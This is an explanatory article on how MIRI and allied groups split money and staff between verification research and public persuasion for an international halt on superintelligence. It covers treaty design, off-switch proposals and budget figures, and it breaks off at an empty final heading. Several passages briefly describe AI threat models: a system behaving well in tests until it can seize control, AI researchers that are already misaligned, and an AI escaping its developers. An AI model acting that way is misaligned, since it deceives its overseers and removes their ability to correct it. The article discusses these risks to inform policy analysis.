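# How organisations that doubt AI alignment divide their effort between verification research and public persuasion

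## What is an AI halt, and why would it need both verification and political will?

An AI halt is an international agreement, of long or indefinite duration, that stops progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially surpasses humans in all important capacities, including scientific, economic and military ones. Nobody has built such a system, though several leading AI companies say they intend to, and no halt exists. The best-known organisation that wants one is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, which turned from technical research to policy and public communication in 2023. MIRI and similar groups have to persuade governments to accept a halt that would require real sacrifices, and governments will want a way to check that their rivals are not cheating. Neither the political will nor the means of verification is in place, and these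 groups must divide their money between the two.

### Why some people want a halt instead of more safety research

Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024), an essay mostly by Rob Bensinger, is the standard text for the pessimistic case. It divides alignment into outer alignment, which means picking the right goal, and inner alignment, which means getting any particular goal into the system at all. MIRI regards inner alignment as the more fundamental difficulty. Engineers create a modern AI by running an automatic training process that adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs score well, rather than by writing its behaviour line by line, and nobody can reliably read from those numbers what goal the system is pursuing. MIRI compares this to natural selection, which shaped humans to pass on their genes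 but left them with a taste for sugar and fat that once led them to nutritious food and now leads them to junk food. Developers improve today's systems by letting them fail and then correcting them, but a system strong enough to seize control might behave well in tests until it had the chance, and developers could not correct it after that.

An alignment pessimist is a person or organisation that thinks researchers are very unlikely to find a way to make superintelligence safe before someone builds it. MIRI, among the most pessimistic, expects human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods. Many researchers put the danger lower. In a 2023 survey of people at top AI conferences, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, all at MIRI,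 cite this survey in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* and argue that a 10% chance would already justify a halt, so a person can want one without sharing MIRI's pessimism.

Someone who is pessimistic about alignment might still respond by spending more on safety research. In *The Problem*, MIRI gives two reasons for doubting that this would be enough. It thinks alignment could take several generations of researchers. It also thinks too few experts could tell sound proposals from merely plausible ones in a crash programme, where the people making the proposals would have strong reasons to oversell them. A newer hope is that AI systems could do the alignment research themselves. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem quickly, and that stronger ones may already be misaligned. They concede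 that the plan might work if companies were far more cautious than they are now. No measurement settles these judgements about the field's prospects. A reader who rates automated research more highly has less reason to want a halt that lasts for decades, though perhaps still some reason to want a short one.

### What a halt would consist of

The most detailed proposal is the draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025. It would leave existing AI products in use and stop the development of more capable ones. It would do this mainly by controlling compute, which means the specialised chips used to train and run AI models and the calculations done on them. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and would require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations,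 or about four times the limit.

The draft also restricts some research, which it admits is normally a bad idea, because a limit on compute alone would become less effective over time. It cites an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of capability fall threefold each year. At that rate, the hundredfold gap between the two thresholds would close in a little over four years. A run that today would need only monitoring could then produce a model as capable as one the treaty now forbids.

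The restrictions would last until the dangers had passed, which could take decades. One possible condition for lifting them is a years-long record of solving alignment problems. The halt would have to be international. By one estimate, a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pact between the United States and China that nobody enforced on other countries might gain a couple of years.

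### The steps from today to a working halt

First, officials have to understand the danger as the pessimists see it. The institute says in its *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* that policymakers will pass and enforce strong enough laws only if they understand that misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, including their own children. Organisations pursue this through persuasion, which here means using media, books, campaigns, protests and briefings to try to change what the public, officials or AI researchers believe and demand.

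Belief alone does not amount to political will, which is the readiness of governments to adopt and enforce a halt despite what they would lose. An Associated Press-NORC poll of early October 2026 found that 64% of US adults think AI is developing too fast, according to the blogger josefely (2026) in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*. Answering a poll requires no sacrifice, but a halt would. Scher and colleagues list lost benefits from AI, the end of the American lead, and losses for industry and financial markets. Legislators have gone further, and Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, describes bills in the United States and Britain that seek a ban. These bills would have no legal force until they passed, and even then they would not bind rival states.

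Next, the major powers have to agree to a halt, and someone has to work out its terms. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its research on AI governance says that a treaty would have to specify which activities it permits and prohibits, how to verify compliance, and how to handle violations. MIRI does not expect governments to sign all this at once, and its *Summary* of the draft treaty outlines a gradual approach. The United States and China would begin by jointly promising not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and each would start tracking its own chips. Later they would notify each other of major training runs, and then negotiate limits.

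Each side then needs verification, a way to check that the other is keeping to the agreement. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) gives the example of parents looking in on a child who is supposed to be brushing her teeth. A nuclear-armed rival is harder to check because it hides what it is doing, and Harack puts AI closer to this case. The steps follow a logical order, not necessarily a chronological one. On MIRI's gradual route, early verification research begins in the first stage, long before anyone accepts a limit.

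Last, governments have to punish violations. Under the draft treaty, a state has five days to answer an inquiry about a suspected breach. Penalties range from extra monitoring to sanctions and, in the extreme case, narrow cyber or military attacks on the facilities involved. Verification only detects violations, so governments need political will again to act on them, possibly years after the signing and under different leaders.

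### Two states that each fear the other will cheat

Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is restrained too. Invented scores for two rival states considering a halt show why. Each state gets 3 if both stop and 1 if both race. If one stops while the other secretly keeps training, the first gets 0 and the second gets 5. Racing therefore scores higher whether the rival stops (5 rather than 3) or races (1 rather than 0). In this situation, known as the prisoner's dilemma, both states race and get 1, although each would have preferred 3.

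If inspectors have a probability *p* of catching a secret project before it succeeds, and discovery simply restarts the race, a cheat expects 5(1 − *p*) + 1*p*, or 5 − 4*p*. Complying is worth 3, so it becomes the better choice once *p* passes one half. If the other states also impose sanctions that push a caught cheat down to −5, the cheat expects 5 − 10*p*, and a one-in-five chance of discovery is enough to cancel the gain. Severe punishment can therefore make up for some weakness in the inspections. Wagman, who used to run Israel's authority against money laundering, reaches a similar conclusion. She writes that perfect verification is impossible, and that the aim should be to make cheating easy enough to detect, and its consequences bad enough, that complying is the better strategy.

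The score of 5 in this example is based on the assumption that a government sees a secret lead in AI as a prize. MIRI says it would not be one, because a superintelligence would destroy everyone, including whoever built it. If both governments believed that, and each knew that the other did, they would be much less tempted to seek such a lead. Persuasion can therefore change the scores, while verification changes *p*. Persuasion is unlikely to be enough on its own, because states would still want the strongest AI that falls short of superintelligence, and neither government can confirm what the other's leaders really believe.

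Past treaties suggest that the need for verification depends on how dangerous a hidden violation would be. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) compares two of them. States accepted the Chemical Weapons Convention only after negotiators had spent decades solving the problem of verification. The Biological Weapons Convention has no verification protocol, partly because the great powers doubted that covert violations would seriously threaten them. Harack and colleagues expect AI to resemble the chemical case, because governments may come to see AI as decisive for their security.

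Verification also lets an honest party prove its honesty. Governments may still resist it. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, some may see it as intrusive, or fear that disclosing even basic facts about the location and capacity of their computers would give away strategic secrets.

### What it means for a constraint to bind

A halt therefore lacks at least two of the conditions it needs, and it matters which one is limiting progress. Suppose a restaurant has forty seats, its kitchen can make twenty dinners an hour, and each diner stays for an hour. The owner needs both tables and stoves, but if she can afford only one purchase, she should buy a stove, because another table wouldn't let her serve more dinners. The kitchen is the binding constraint. Once it can make forty dinners an hour, the seats become the constraint instead. But if stoves take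 a year to arrive, she may have to order one well before the kitchen becomes the constraint.

The binding constraint on a halt is the missing condition where progress would most raise the chance of a halt. A better inspection device would change little this year if no major government wants a halt, and another advertising campaign would do little to help governments that want one but cannot check each other. Delivery time is a problem here too. The UN board estimates that sophisticated verification built into AI chips would take a few years to develop and install widely enough.

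### Three kinds of work, and who does them

Verification research studies how one state could detect another's violations. For example, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a MIRI report, assumes opponents who might spend billions of dollars to evade the checks. Treaty and policy design covers what the rules should be, who administers them and what happens to violators. It includes the draft by Scher and colleagues and most of the work on what MIRI calls the off switch, the legal and technical capability to stop dangerous AI development if governments later decide to. The two fields are easy to confuse because treaties contain verification clauses. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes them, since a state might prove beyond doubt that it obeyed a limit on training and the limit might still be the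 wrong one.

Persuasion is the easiest of the three to recognise. In November 2026 MIRI launched a campaign called "Do not accept", with a video meant for cinemas and plans for outdoor advertising in New York. Forum user rcc (2026) complained in *rcc's Shortform* that the campaign never explained what superintelligence was.

Plenty of work fits more than one category. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, told a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony published by openparliament.ca, that the political will for a halt does not yet exist and that countries should build the capability anyway. He also described MIRI's model treaty to the committee, which was both persuasion and policy design, since officials who react to a draft help improve it. Staff are just as hard to classify by type of work. Aaron Scher of MIRI, for example, is the first author of the draft treaty, a co-author of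 the Oxford verification report by Harack and colleagues, and a participant in the expert roundtable behind the UN brief.

Besides MIRI, three campaigning organisations matter most here:

- ControlAI is a campaign group that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, as ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* explains. Its head, Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urges them not to wait for another warning shot, an alarming AI event short of catastrophe.
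- The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit whose chief executive, Anthony Aguirre, warns that unchecked development could end with machines running civilisation, according to Scripps News' *Millions back demand for human control of AI as safety debate intensifies* (2026).
- PauseAI is a volunteer movement best known for street protests. It joined ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute in endorsing *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a call to keep humans in charge of AI.

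Much of the verification research comes from outside the organisations that want a halt. Harack and colleagues worked mainly through the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a university research group, and most of Baker's team is at RAND, an American policy research institute. Neither report calls for a halt. An organisation that wants one can expect some of this research to go ahead without its funding, which weakens the case for spending more of its own money on verification.

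## Why did MIRI turn from alignment research to communications and policy?

MIRI had changed direction several times before it gave up most of its earlier work to prioritise policy and communications. According to its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, which announced the new priority, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the organisation in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky concluded that this assumption was wrong, and MIRI turned to alignment around 2003. From about 2006 to 2012 it mostly built communities of people who cared about threats to human survival. In 2013 it moved to agent foundations, the theoretical study of how an idealised reasoner would form beliefs and make decisions, and in 2017 to a more engineering-heavy programme of alignment research.

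### The research push that failed

In its 2017 programme, MIRI looked for a way to build AI without gradient descent, the automatic training process that produces nearly all modern systems. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, hoped to develop practical foundations for AI that would be easier to align. MIRI kept most of the work private, so outsiders cannot easily judge how close it came to succeeding.

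In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (December 2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep their main efforts there. He could not say whether MIRI had done the work badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was flawed. Slow progress was part of the problem, because Soares thought somebody would eventually build human-level AI whether or not alignment researchers had finished their work. On that view, a slow line of research is worth dropping even if it would succeed in the end.

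MIRI's leaders were no more hopeful about most of the methods other researchers favoured. Some staff left, others tried to rescue the old programme, and others began new experiments. MIRI said it might host a wider mix of research, commit to one new approach, or carry ideas from the 2017 work into later plans. All three strategies were forms of alignment research, and none involved the public or governments. MIRI had lost faith in its own research, and in most of everyone else's, more than two years before it took up campaigning, so pessimism about alignment did not by itself lead it to persuasion.

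During 2021 and 2022 MIRI looked for better plans, supported some smaller research programmes, debated with others in the field and wrote up its views. In a later comment on MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, an employee said that a large research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. Yudkowsky wrote in late 2021 that he saw no way out "through hard work alone".

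MIRI held back from turning to governments at this point because it thought the obstacles to an international ban were so obvious that even a faltering technical effort offered more hope. It was also wary of publicity. A staff member commenting on MIRI's October 2023 leadership announcement recalled a long-standing view inside the organisation that talking about how powerful AI could become would only excite people and speed up its development.

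### Two changes of mind in 2023

One reason was that MIRI lost further hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time. The language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 impressed some MIRI staff more than they had expected. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, their median forecast was that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most mental tasks, would arrive in nine years. The mean was 14.6 years, pulled up by one forecast of 52 years. MIRI thought alignment might take several generations, which is much longer than nine years.

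MIRI also became more hopeful about governments after the response to Yudkowsky's March 2023 article in TIME, "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down". He called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large new training runs, enforced by an international agreement. Harlan Stewart, who writes MIRI's newsletter, reported that the article was the most viewed page on TIME's website for a week and led to worried questions at a White House press briefing. The same year, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined hundreds of scientists and public figures in signing a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. MIRI also gave weight to public warnings from Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind modern AI.

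In December 2023 Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, was one of sixteen participants in a US Senate forum on AI and doomsday scenarios. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, opened it by asking them for their "p(doom)", the probability they gave to an AI catastrophe. MIRI wrote that at the start of the year it would not have predicted this level of interest. According to the Washington Examiner's *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence*, some participants took the existential threat seriously, while others doubted that an AI that dangerous would arrive soon.

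Web traffic and a senator's question are evidence of attention rather than political will. MIRI itself called its communications a "moderate success" and said that public opinion would have to shift further before governments acted. The reception mattered so much to MIRI because it had expected a poor one. Its staff were used to failing to persuade people in the technology industry, and one of them wrote in October 2023 that they had wrongly assumed everyone else would react the same way. A better reception than expected is a good reason to try more persuasion, but it gives little indication of how much persuasion can achieve.

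The TIME article also drew criticism for Yudkowsky's statement that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. A staff member who helped edit the article later said that MIRI had not foreseen how readers would take this, and that she was comfortable calling the wording a mistake.

Bourgon took over from Soares as MIRI's leader, on a trial basis in February 2023 and formally in June. In MIRI's October announcement, Soares explained that morale had been low and he had seen few hopeful paths. He said wider awareness of AI had since opened "new social and political possibilities", which he thought Bourgon was better placed to use.

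### Policy first, with communications in support

In its January 2024 update, MIRI set three objectives. The policy objective was to raise the chance that the major governments would agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until humanity understood it far better. The communications objective was to explain MIRI's view of the situation to a broad audience. The research objective was to continue some alignment work and carry out studies that would support the other two objectives. MIRI expected policy and communications to take priority over research. It described communications as "instrumental support" for policy, but also thought that speaking candidly was a good default in its own right.

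MIRI doubted that alignment research would succeed in time unless policy halted AI development, but it had not decided that the research was useless. Its leaders disagreed about how to use the time a halt would provide. Soares and Yudkowsky thought people should find ways to make humans smarter before attempting alignment, for instance by copying human minds into computers. One reader asked why the next hour of effort should not go into making humans smarter instead of into a halt. Another answered that copying minds was probably decades away and dangerous AI only a few years away.

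The ranking also reflects MIRI's purpose more than its staff's daily work. MIRI is a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, which limits how much of its budget, including salaries, it can spend on trying to influence legislation. In October 2023 its staff thought they were unlikely to set up a separate policy division, and preferred to advise allied groups such as the Center for AI Policy. One of them added that dealing directly with policymakers was well outside MIRI's expertise. Broad public communication was closer to that expertise.

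MIRI's alignment research soon shrank further. MIRI announced in its June 2024 newsletter that the Agent Foundations team would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. Abram Demski, one of its members, wrote more bluntly in *Leaving MIRI seeking funding* that MIRI had eliminated the team as part of its change of strategy.

### A dissent from MIRI's research manager

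The January update included an objection from inside MIRI, in a footnote to the ranking. The footnote begins "Lisa comments", evidently referring to Lisa Thiergart, whom MIRI had hired in 2023 to manage its research and who is thanked by her full name in the post.

Thiergart agreed that MIRI could help in the short term by pushing for effective regulation, but she thought its comparative advantage over a longer period lay in research rather than communications. She wanted it to keep a substantial focus on research and to hire more people who run experiments. She also wanted the research to shift towards working out which measurements of an AI system regulators should rely on when they write a safety standard, and how to make those measurements properly. Nobody had settled this, and she thought it should be a priority for at least the next year or two, with organisations outside the AI companies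 helping to answer it. Even MIRI's abstract work on agent foundations might supply some of the theory.

She also disagreed about the audience. She saw the most serious gap as a lack of strong technical arguments, ideally backed by experimental evidence, for government science advisers, regulators and decision-makers at AI laboratories. Public communications that relied on philosophical arguments would not, she thought, fill that gap. She expected to achieve more by influencing the laboratories and building a consensus among researchers than by hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years.

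Her case is strongest if officials mostly defer to experts, since a minister who hears that scientists are divided has an easy reason to wait. It is weaker if the goal is to halt AI development, because better standards and better-informed laboratories could make development safer without stopping it, and MIRI did not expect companies to stop themselves. In *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*, Bourgon (2023) had told the senators that AI companies faced a "nigh-insurmountable financial incentive" to keep building more capable models even when the risks were severe.

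MIRI did adopt much of what she wanted. Stewart reported in April 2024 that it was launching a technical governance team, with Thiergart and the researcher Peter Barnett as its first members. The team was to look for weaknesses in companies' voluntary safety policies, study alternative standards, respond to consultations by bodies such as the European Union and the United Nations, and advise policymakers. MIRI's later work on verification came from this team, so the change of strategy replaced one kind of research with another as well as moving effort into persuasion.

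### Would the change discourage technical work?

A commenter on the copy of the update posted to the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people interested in AI risk debate strategy, was harsher. The commenter said that most of the applause came from people who had no political power but might have helped solve the technical problem. The commenter predicted that MIRI would probably fail to gain much influence and would succeed only in dissuading people from technical research.

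MIRI had already answered the first half of this in the update. It conceded that policy efforts seemed "very unlikely to save us", but said that every other plan it knew of seemed even less likely to work. A plan that will probably fail can still be the right choice if the alternatives are more likely to fail. The worry about discouragement remains, because MIRI's announcement could affect many researchers it did not employ.

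The disagreement depends on how likely people think alignment research is to succeed, as some invented numbers illustrate. Suppose the announcement drives away a tenth of alignment researchers, and the chance of solving alignment in time falls by the same proportion. For someone who put that chance at 2%, the loss is 0.2 percentage points, and a campaign that makes a lasting halt one point more likely easily outweighs it. For someone who put it at 50%, the loss is five points, far more than the same campaign gains. MIRI's answer is therefore reasonable for people who share its pessimism about research, but gives others little reason to agree. MIRI also did not estimate how much its campaign would raise the chance of a halt, so even a pessimist had to take that benefit on trust.

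### The demand for a worldwide shutdown

Gretta Duleba, MIRI's communications manager, set out the new approach in May 2024 in the *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*. The stated aim was to convince the major powers to shut down development of the most advanced ("frontier") AI systems worldwide. Duleba feared that the usual political process would reduce any lesser bill to an ineffective compromise. MIRI therefore wanted to "shatter" the Overton window, the range of ideas that people treat as politically respectable, rather than nudge it.

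This explains the blunt tone. Colleagues elsewhere had advised Duleba to be more diplomatic and to save her credibility. She replied that many organisations already did this, and that many of their staff privately agreed with MIRI but said something milder in public. She also thought that audiences could tell when someone was manipulating them, and that a watered-down message would never persuade anyone to take such a drastic step. She accepted that MIRI might lose some invitations in the short term.

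MIRI mainly wanted to reach policymakers and their staff. It also wanted to reach their advisers, particularly those with a background in national security, and the general public, because elected officials want to please voters. It did not expect to convince a large majority of recognised AI experts and did not think it had to. Duleba and Thiergart differed sharply on this point, since one of Thiergart's main hopes was to build a consensus among researchers.

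Readers' comments on the strategy lend some support to Thiergart. One critic put the chance of human extinction from AI this century below 20%, and thought several people at MIRI put it above 80% if there was no global pause. He found their arguments too informal to test, and objected that MIRI wanted to shut down a whole field while making few predictions that anyone could check before the catastrophe. A defender replied that an outcome can be easier to predict than the path to it, as the climate in 2100 is easier to predict than the weather in two months. Another commenter replied that climate scientists who forecast 2100 can usually say something about 2040 and 2070 too, so MIRI's theory ought to yield some predictions about the years before disaster. A government science adviser would probably raise the same objection.

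Duleba also said MIRI would leave organising protests and building demonstrations of frightening AI abilities to others. Protests did not suit its strengths, and she thought the most worrying abilities could not appear in a demonstration until it was too late. She planned to start with material that would last for years, including a new website and a short book for general readers, and to use interviews and social media to bring people to it.

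MIRI turned to persuasion because it firmly believed that governments had to act, but it was much less sure how to persuade them. It had little evidence about which methods worked. Duleba wrote that the effectiveness of opinion pieces, podcasts and interviews was hard to measure, so MIRI would keep trying all of them. Howe's *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap* reports that MIRI's writers agreed on the need for a global halt but varied surprisingly in their ideas of how to bring one about and how audiences think. By spring 2024 Duleba had concluded that these differences were a major obstacle to finishing anything.

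### The off switch as a smaller request

MIRI knew that governments were not ready to shut anything down, so it also made the less dramatic request that governments and AI laboratories install an off switch for possible later use. Duleba's version included international compute controls strong enough to halt any dangerous project, and quick procedures for using them.

In his December 2023 statement to the Senate, Bourgon asked Congress for a registry of advanced AI chips that would record where they were, who owned them, what they were for and how many were in each cluster. He also asked it to fund research into how to verify whether a cluster was being used for AI development. In the longer term, he wanted an alliance of countries to confine the most advanced hardware to a limited number of large clusters under uniform monitoring, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. MIRI was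 asking the government to pay for verification research several months before it announced its own governance team.

The off switch is easier to accept than a halt because nobody has to stop anything today. Barnett and Scher (2025) give the fullest account of it in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, the research agenda of MIRI's technical governance team. They argue that an official could support an off switch without believing that misaligned AI threatens human survival, since the same monitoring would help against terrorists and the spread of dangerous capabilities. The off switch would also save time if opinion changed suddenly. MIRI had suggested in its January 2024 update that groundwork might be useful after a major AI disaster that people survived.

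An off switch is a smaller request, so MIRI needs less persuasion to get it, but it still requires some political will. Companies would have to report their chips, governments would have to pay for inspectors, and somebody would have to hold the power to press the switch. Barnett and Scher call buy-in from key decision-makers the most difficult hurdle to building an off switch.

Much of the design for an AI off switch was also missing. Barnett and Scher ask, for example, whether a US president who wanted to halt AI development tomorrow would have the legal power to do it, which parts of the switch take a long time to prepare, and whether a US-only version would be a useful start. Using the switch on a false alarm would do harm, and using it too late could be fatal. A powerful authority might also abuse it, so they favour a treaty with the same rules for every member over control by one country.

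### Four futures in the 2025 research agenda

Barnett and Scher published their agenda of about 400 research questions in May 2025. They note that it gives their team's views, not those of MIRI as a whole. They organise the questions around four ways governments might respond to advanced AI, and rate the danger in each. In the table, "lock-in" means that the world becomes stuck with a harmful arrangement, such as a stable global dictatorship.

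| Scenario | What happens | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Countries build the means to stop dangerous AI, then use them together | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | The US government races to build advanced AI and to control its development worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | Private companies continue with little government intervention | High | High | Medium | Medium |
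| Threat of sabotage | Rival states keep AI progress slow by threatening to disrupt each other's projects | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Barnett and Scher favour the off switch and halt, and call the other three strategies reckless. The ratings are their own judgements, based mainly on the scenario descriptions, of how dangerous each future would be once the world was in it. The ratings do not account for how hard it would be to get there. "Difficult to implement" is listed as a drawback of a halt but does not affect its low scores. A reader could accept the whole table and still prefer another strategy because they think governments will never agree to the safest one.

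The agenda divides a halt into stages. If an emergency triggers the halt, governments must first deal with the immediate danger, such as an AI system that has escaped from its developers. A short pause of months or years would then give them time to prepare a moratorium that could last decades. The United States might begin the pause alone if it had a large enough lead, but otherwise China would have to stop at the same time. The size of the US lead therefore affects how much verification must be ready on the first day. The team's draft treaty later filled in some of these details.

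The four futures can also turn into one another. An American project might switch to a halt if its leaders decided that continuing was too dangerous. Mutual threats of sabotage keep AI progress slow only if each state can see what the other is building, and Barnett and Scher think this might require so much coordination that the arrangement would resemble an off switch. They expect much research to be useful in several scenarios, including work on preventing the spread of AI technology and on judging what other countries' systems can do. Some of the team's research could therefore be useful even if MIRI never persuaded governments to stop.

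## How does MIRI divide its money and staff?

In January 2024, MIRI ranked policy first and described communications as support for it. In 2025, it spent more than twice as much on outreach as on research, which includes most of its policy work. These categories only roughly show how MIRI divides its effort between persuasion and verification, because outreach includes some verification work and research includes some persuasion, along with much that is neither.

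### From a research budget to an outreach budget

In December 2025 MIRI (2025) launched its first fundraiser in six years, and told donors that it expected to have spent about $7.1M by the end of that year. Its median projection for 2026 was about $8M, though it thought the total might pass $10M if it grew quickly. A footnote to the appeal breaks the projection down into $2.6M for operations, $3.2M for outreach and $2.3M for research. (The parts add up to slightly more than $8M because of rounding.)

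Operations pays for the office and administration that everyone at MIRI uses, so it is more useful to compare outreach and research. Together they come to $5.5M, of which outreach takes 58% and research 42%. Staff costs are almost equal, at $2M for outreach and $2.1M for research. The gap comes from programme money (spending on things other than a team's own staff), of which outreach was to get $1.2M and research $0.2M. This is partly because researchers mostly need salaries and time, while a communications team can also buy advertisements, events and videos.

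The audited accounts for 2025, published in July 2026, show spending weighted even more towards outreach. According to its *Financial Statements*, MIRI spent $7.66M that year, about $500,000 more than it had told donors to expect.

| | 2024, actual | 2025, actual | 2026, projected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | $3.25M | $1.76M | $2.3M |
| Outreach | $1.76M | $3.80M | $3.2M |
| Operations and fundraising | $1.47M | $2.09M | $2.6M |
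| Total | $6.48M | $7.66M | About $8M |
| Outreach as a share of outreach plus research | 35% | 68% | 58% |

MIRI's spending on outreach more than doubled in a year, and its spending on research fell by almost half. Much of the extra outreach money probably went on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares published in September 2025, which was the communications team's main project that year. MIRI's advertising bill rose from $250 to about $350,000. Its payments to contractors doubled to $1.46M, about two thirds of which was for outreach. The book earned MIRI about $378,000, far less than it cost to produce and promote.

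The fall in research spending is poor evidence that MIRI cut back on verification. The 2024 figure includes half a year's pay for the Agent Foundations team, which left that June and did not work on verification. MIRI also divides salaries between spending categories by estimating how its staff spend their time. If Soares and Yudkowsky moved their hours from research to the book, the accounts would show less research and more outreach with no change in staff.

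MIRI's projection for 2026 would have shifted the balance of spending part of the way back towards research. In 2025, MIRI spent about $1.5M on salaries, benefits and payroll taxes for research staff, and about $2.15M for outreach staff. If the projected "people costs" cover roughly the same things, it planned to spend about 40% more on research staff and about the same on outreach staff. It made this plan before it knew how much its fundraiser would raise.

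### What the teams do

MIRI tells job applicants that its efforts are "largely split between technical governance research and communications". The communications team runs the newsletter, website and social media, and works to get MIRI's ideas into other people's articles and videos. The governance team studies how governments could halt the development of superintelligence, and talks to officials and think tanks that might be interested. It also answers government consultations and mentors junior researchers. In 2024 and 2025 it joined the working groups that helped write a code of practice under the European Union's AI Act.

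The table shows the number of people on MIRI's *Team* page in spring 2026, grouped by job title and, for some researchers, by MIRI's announcements about them elsewhere.

| Group | People listed | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Communications | 10 | Writing, media contacts, social media, tracking the public debate |
| Technical governance | 6 | Verification, treaty design, regulation, forecasting, briefing officials |
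| Other research | 3 | Mainly alignment, including how to build an AI that accepts correction |
| Operations | 2 | Office and administration |
| Leadership | 5 | Bourgon, Soares, Yudkowsky, and the heads of operations and finance |

MIRI's staff don't divide their work strictly by job title. Bourgon, Soares and the governance researchers have done most of MIRI's talking to policymakers and national security officials, so a governance researcher's salary pays for some persuasion. Communications staff also help with governance work. When MIRI advertised for communications staff in December 2025, it described an imaginary team meeting in which one writer had spent the week cutting a governance document to two thirds of its length.

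### How much of the research is verification?

The 42% for research in the 2026 projection overstates MIRI's work on verification. It includes alignment research, which MIRI still supports on a small scale. At the end of 2025 MIRI also held about $193,000 that donors had restricted to a research programme named after Sam Eisenstat, one of the three researchers outside the governance team. MIRI lists other subjects for the governance team too, including proposals for regulation, forecasting, how AI could become dangerous, and flaws in companies' safety plans. An older MIRI page about the team describes three researchers who were on the team at the time. Only Aaron Scher worked mainly on verification. David Abecassis worked on strategy, and Peter Barnett worked on tests of AI systems and their use in regulation.

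MIRI also counts some governance work as outreach, though it has not said how much. This creates a smaller error in the opposite direction. If the work is mostly researchers briefing officials, counting it as research instead would add little to the verification figure.

MIRI publishes no figure for verification alone, but the governance team's output allows a rough estimate. The team's blog, where MIRI posts its shorter work, carried nine items between January and 9 September 2026. Judging by their titles and summaries, five are mainly about verification:

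- a set of answers to common questions about checking how chips are used
- a study of limiting the connections between groups of chips so that they cannot take part in a large training run
- a study of secure areas inside chips that could allow monitoring without exposing private data
- a survey of ways to stop information leaking out of a data centre through signals such as its power use
- a post on catching illegal training runs that someone has spread across many sites

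The other four are a reading guide, a podcast, a post on warning shots and a study of compute thresholds. MIRI also released three longer governance papers in late June, two of them on verification, which brings the verification total to seven of twelve items, or 58%. The share is lower in the blog's full list, which goes back to March 2025 and includes many posts about the draft treaty. Six of its nineteen items, or 32%, are mainly about verification.

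Six of the nine researchers on the spring staff list belonged to the governance team. If all nine cost about the same, the team's share of the $2.3M research budget is roughly $1.5M. If 32% to 58% of that goes to verification, verification gets $0.5M to $0.9M, or 9% to 16% of what MIRI planned to spend on research and outreach together. Outreach would then get about 3.5 to 6.5 times as much as verification.

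This estimate could easily be wrong by half. It gives a short list of answers the same weight as a report that took months. Some of the items came from fellows or students on outside programmes, whom MIRI does not pay as staff. The count also misses the team's unpublished work, and the team's dealings with policymakers and other researchers are private by default, according to MIRI's job advertisement *Manager (Technical Governance Team)*. Even Scher does not spend all his time on verification. In 2026 he wrote a general statement of MIRI's position that Bourgon, Soares and Yudkowsky endorsed.

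If everything the governance team does counted as verification, including the treaty and the forecasts, verification would get about $1.5M, or 28% of the money for research and outreach. Outreach would still get twice as much, so the ranking is much more certain than the percentages.

### New money in 2026

MIRI drew on its savings in 2025, when donations and grants covered only about 30% of its spending. It told donors that it had enough money for another 15 months. It wanted to raise $6M from its fundraiser, which would have given it about two years. In December, MIRI did not know whether it would add one or two people to its communications team or many more, partly because it did not know what it could afford.

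MIRI's 2025 fundraiser raised $3.4M, well short of its target, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). About 350 donors, more than half of them new to MIRI, gave $1.8M, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant-maker, gave $1.6M in matching money. In January 2026 an anonymous donor offered another $2.9M to complete the original goal, and soon afterwards Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10M.

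These sums total $16.3M, about two years of spending at the projected rate. MIRI said the money had roughly tripled its reserves and would let it hire with much more confidence. So after January, MIRI had much less financial reason to keep either team small.

### Where the new staff went

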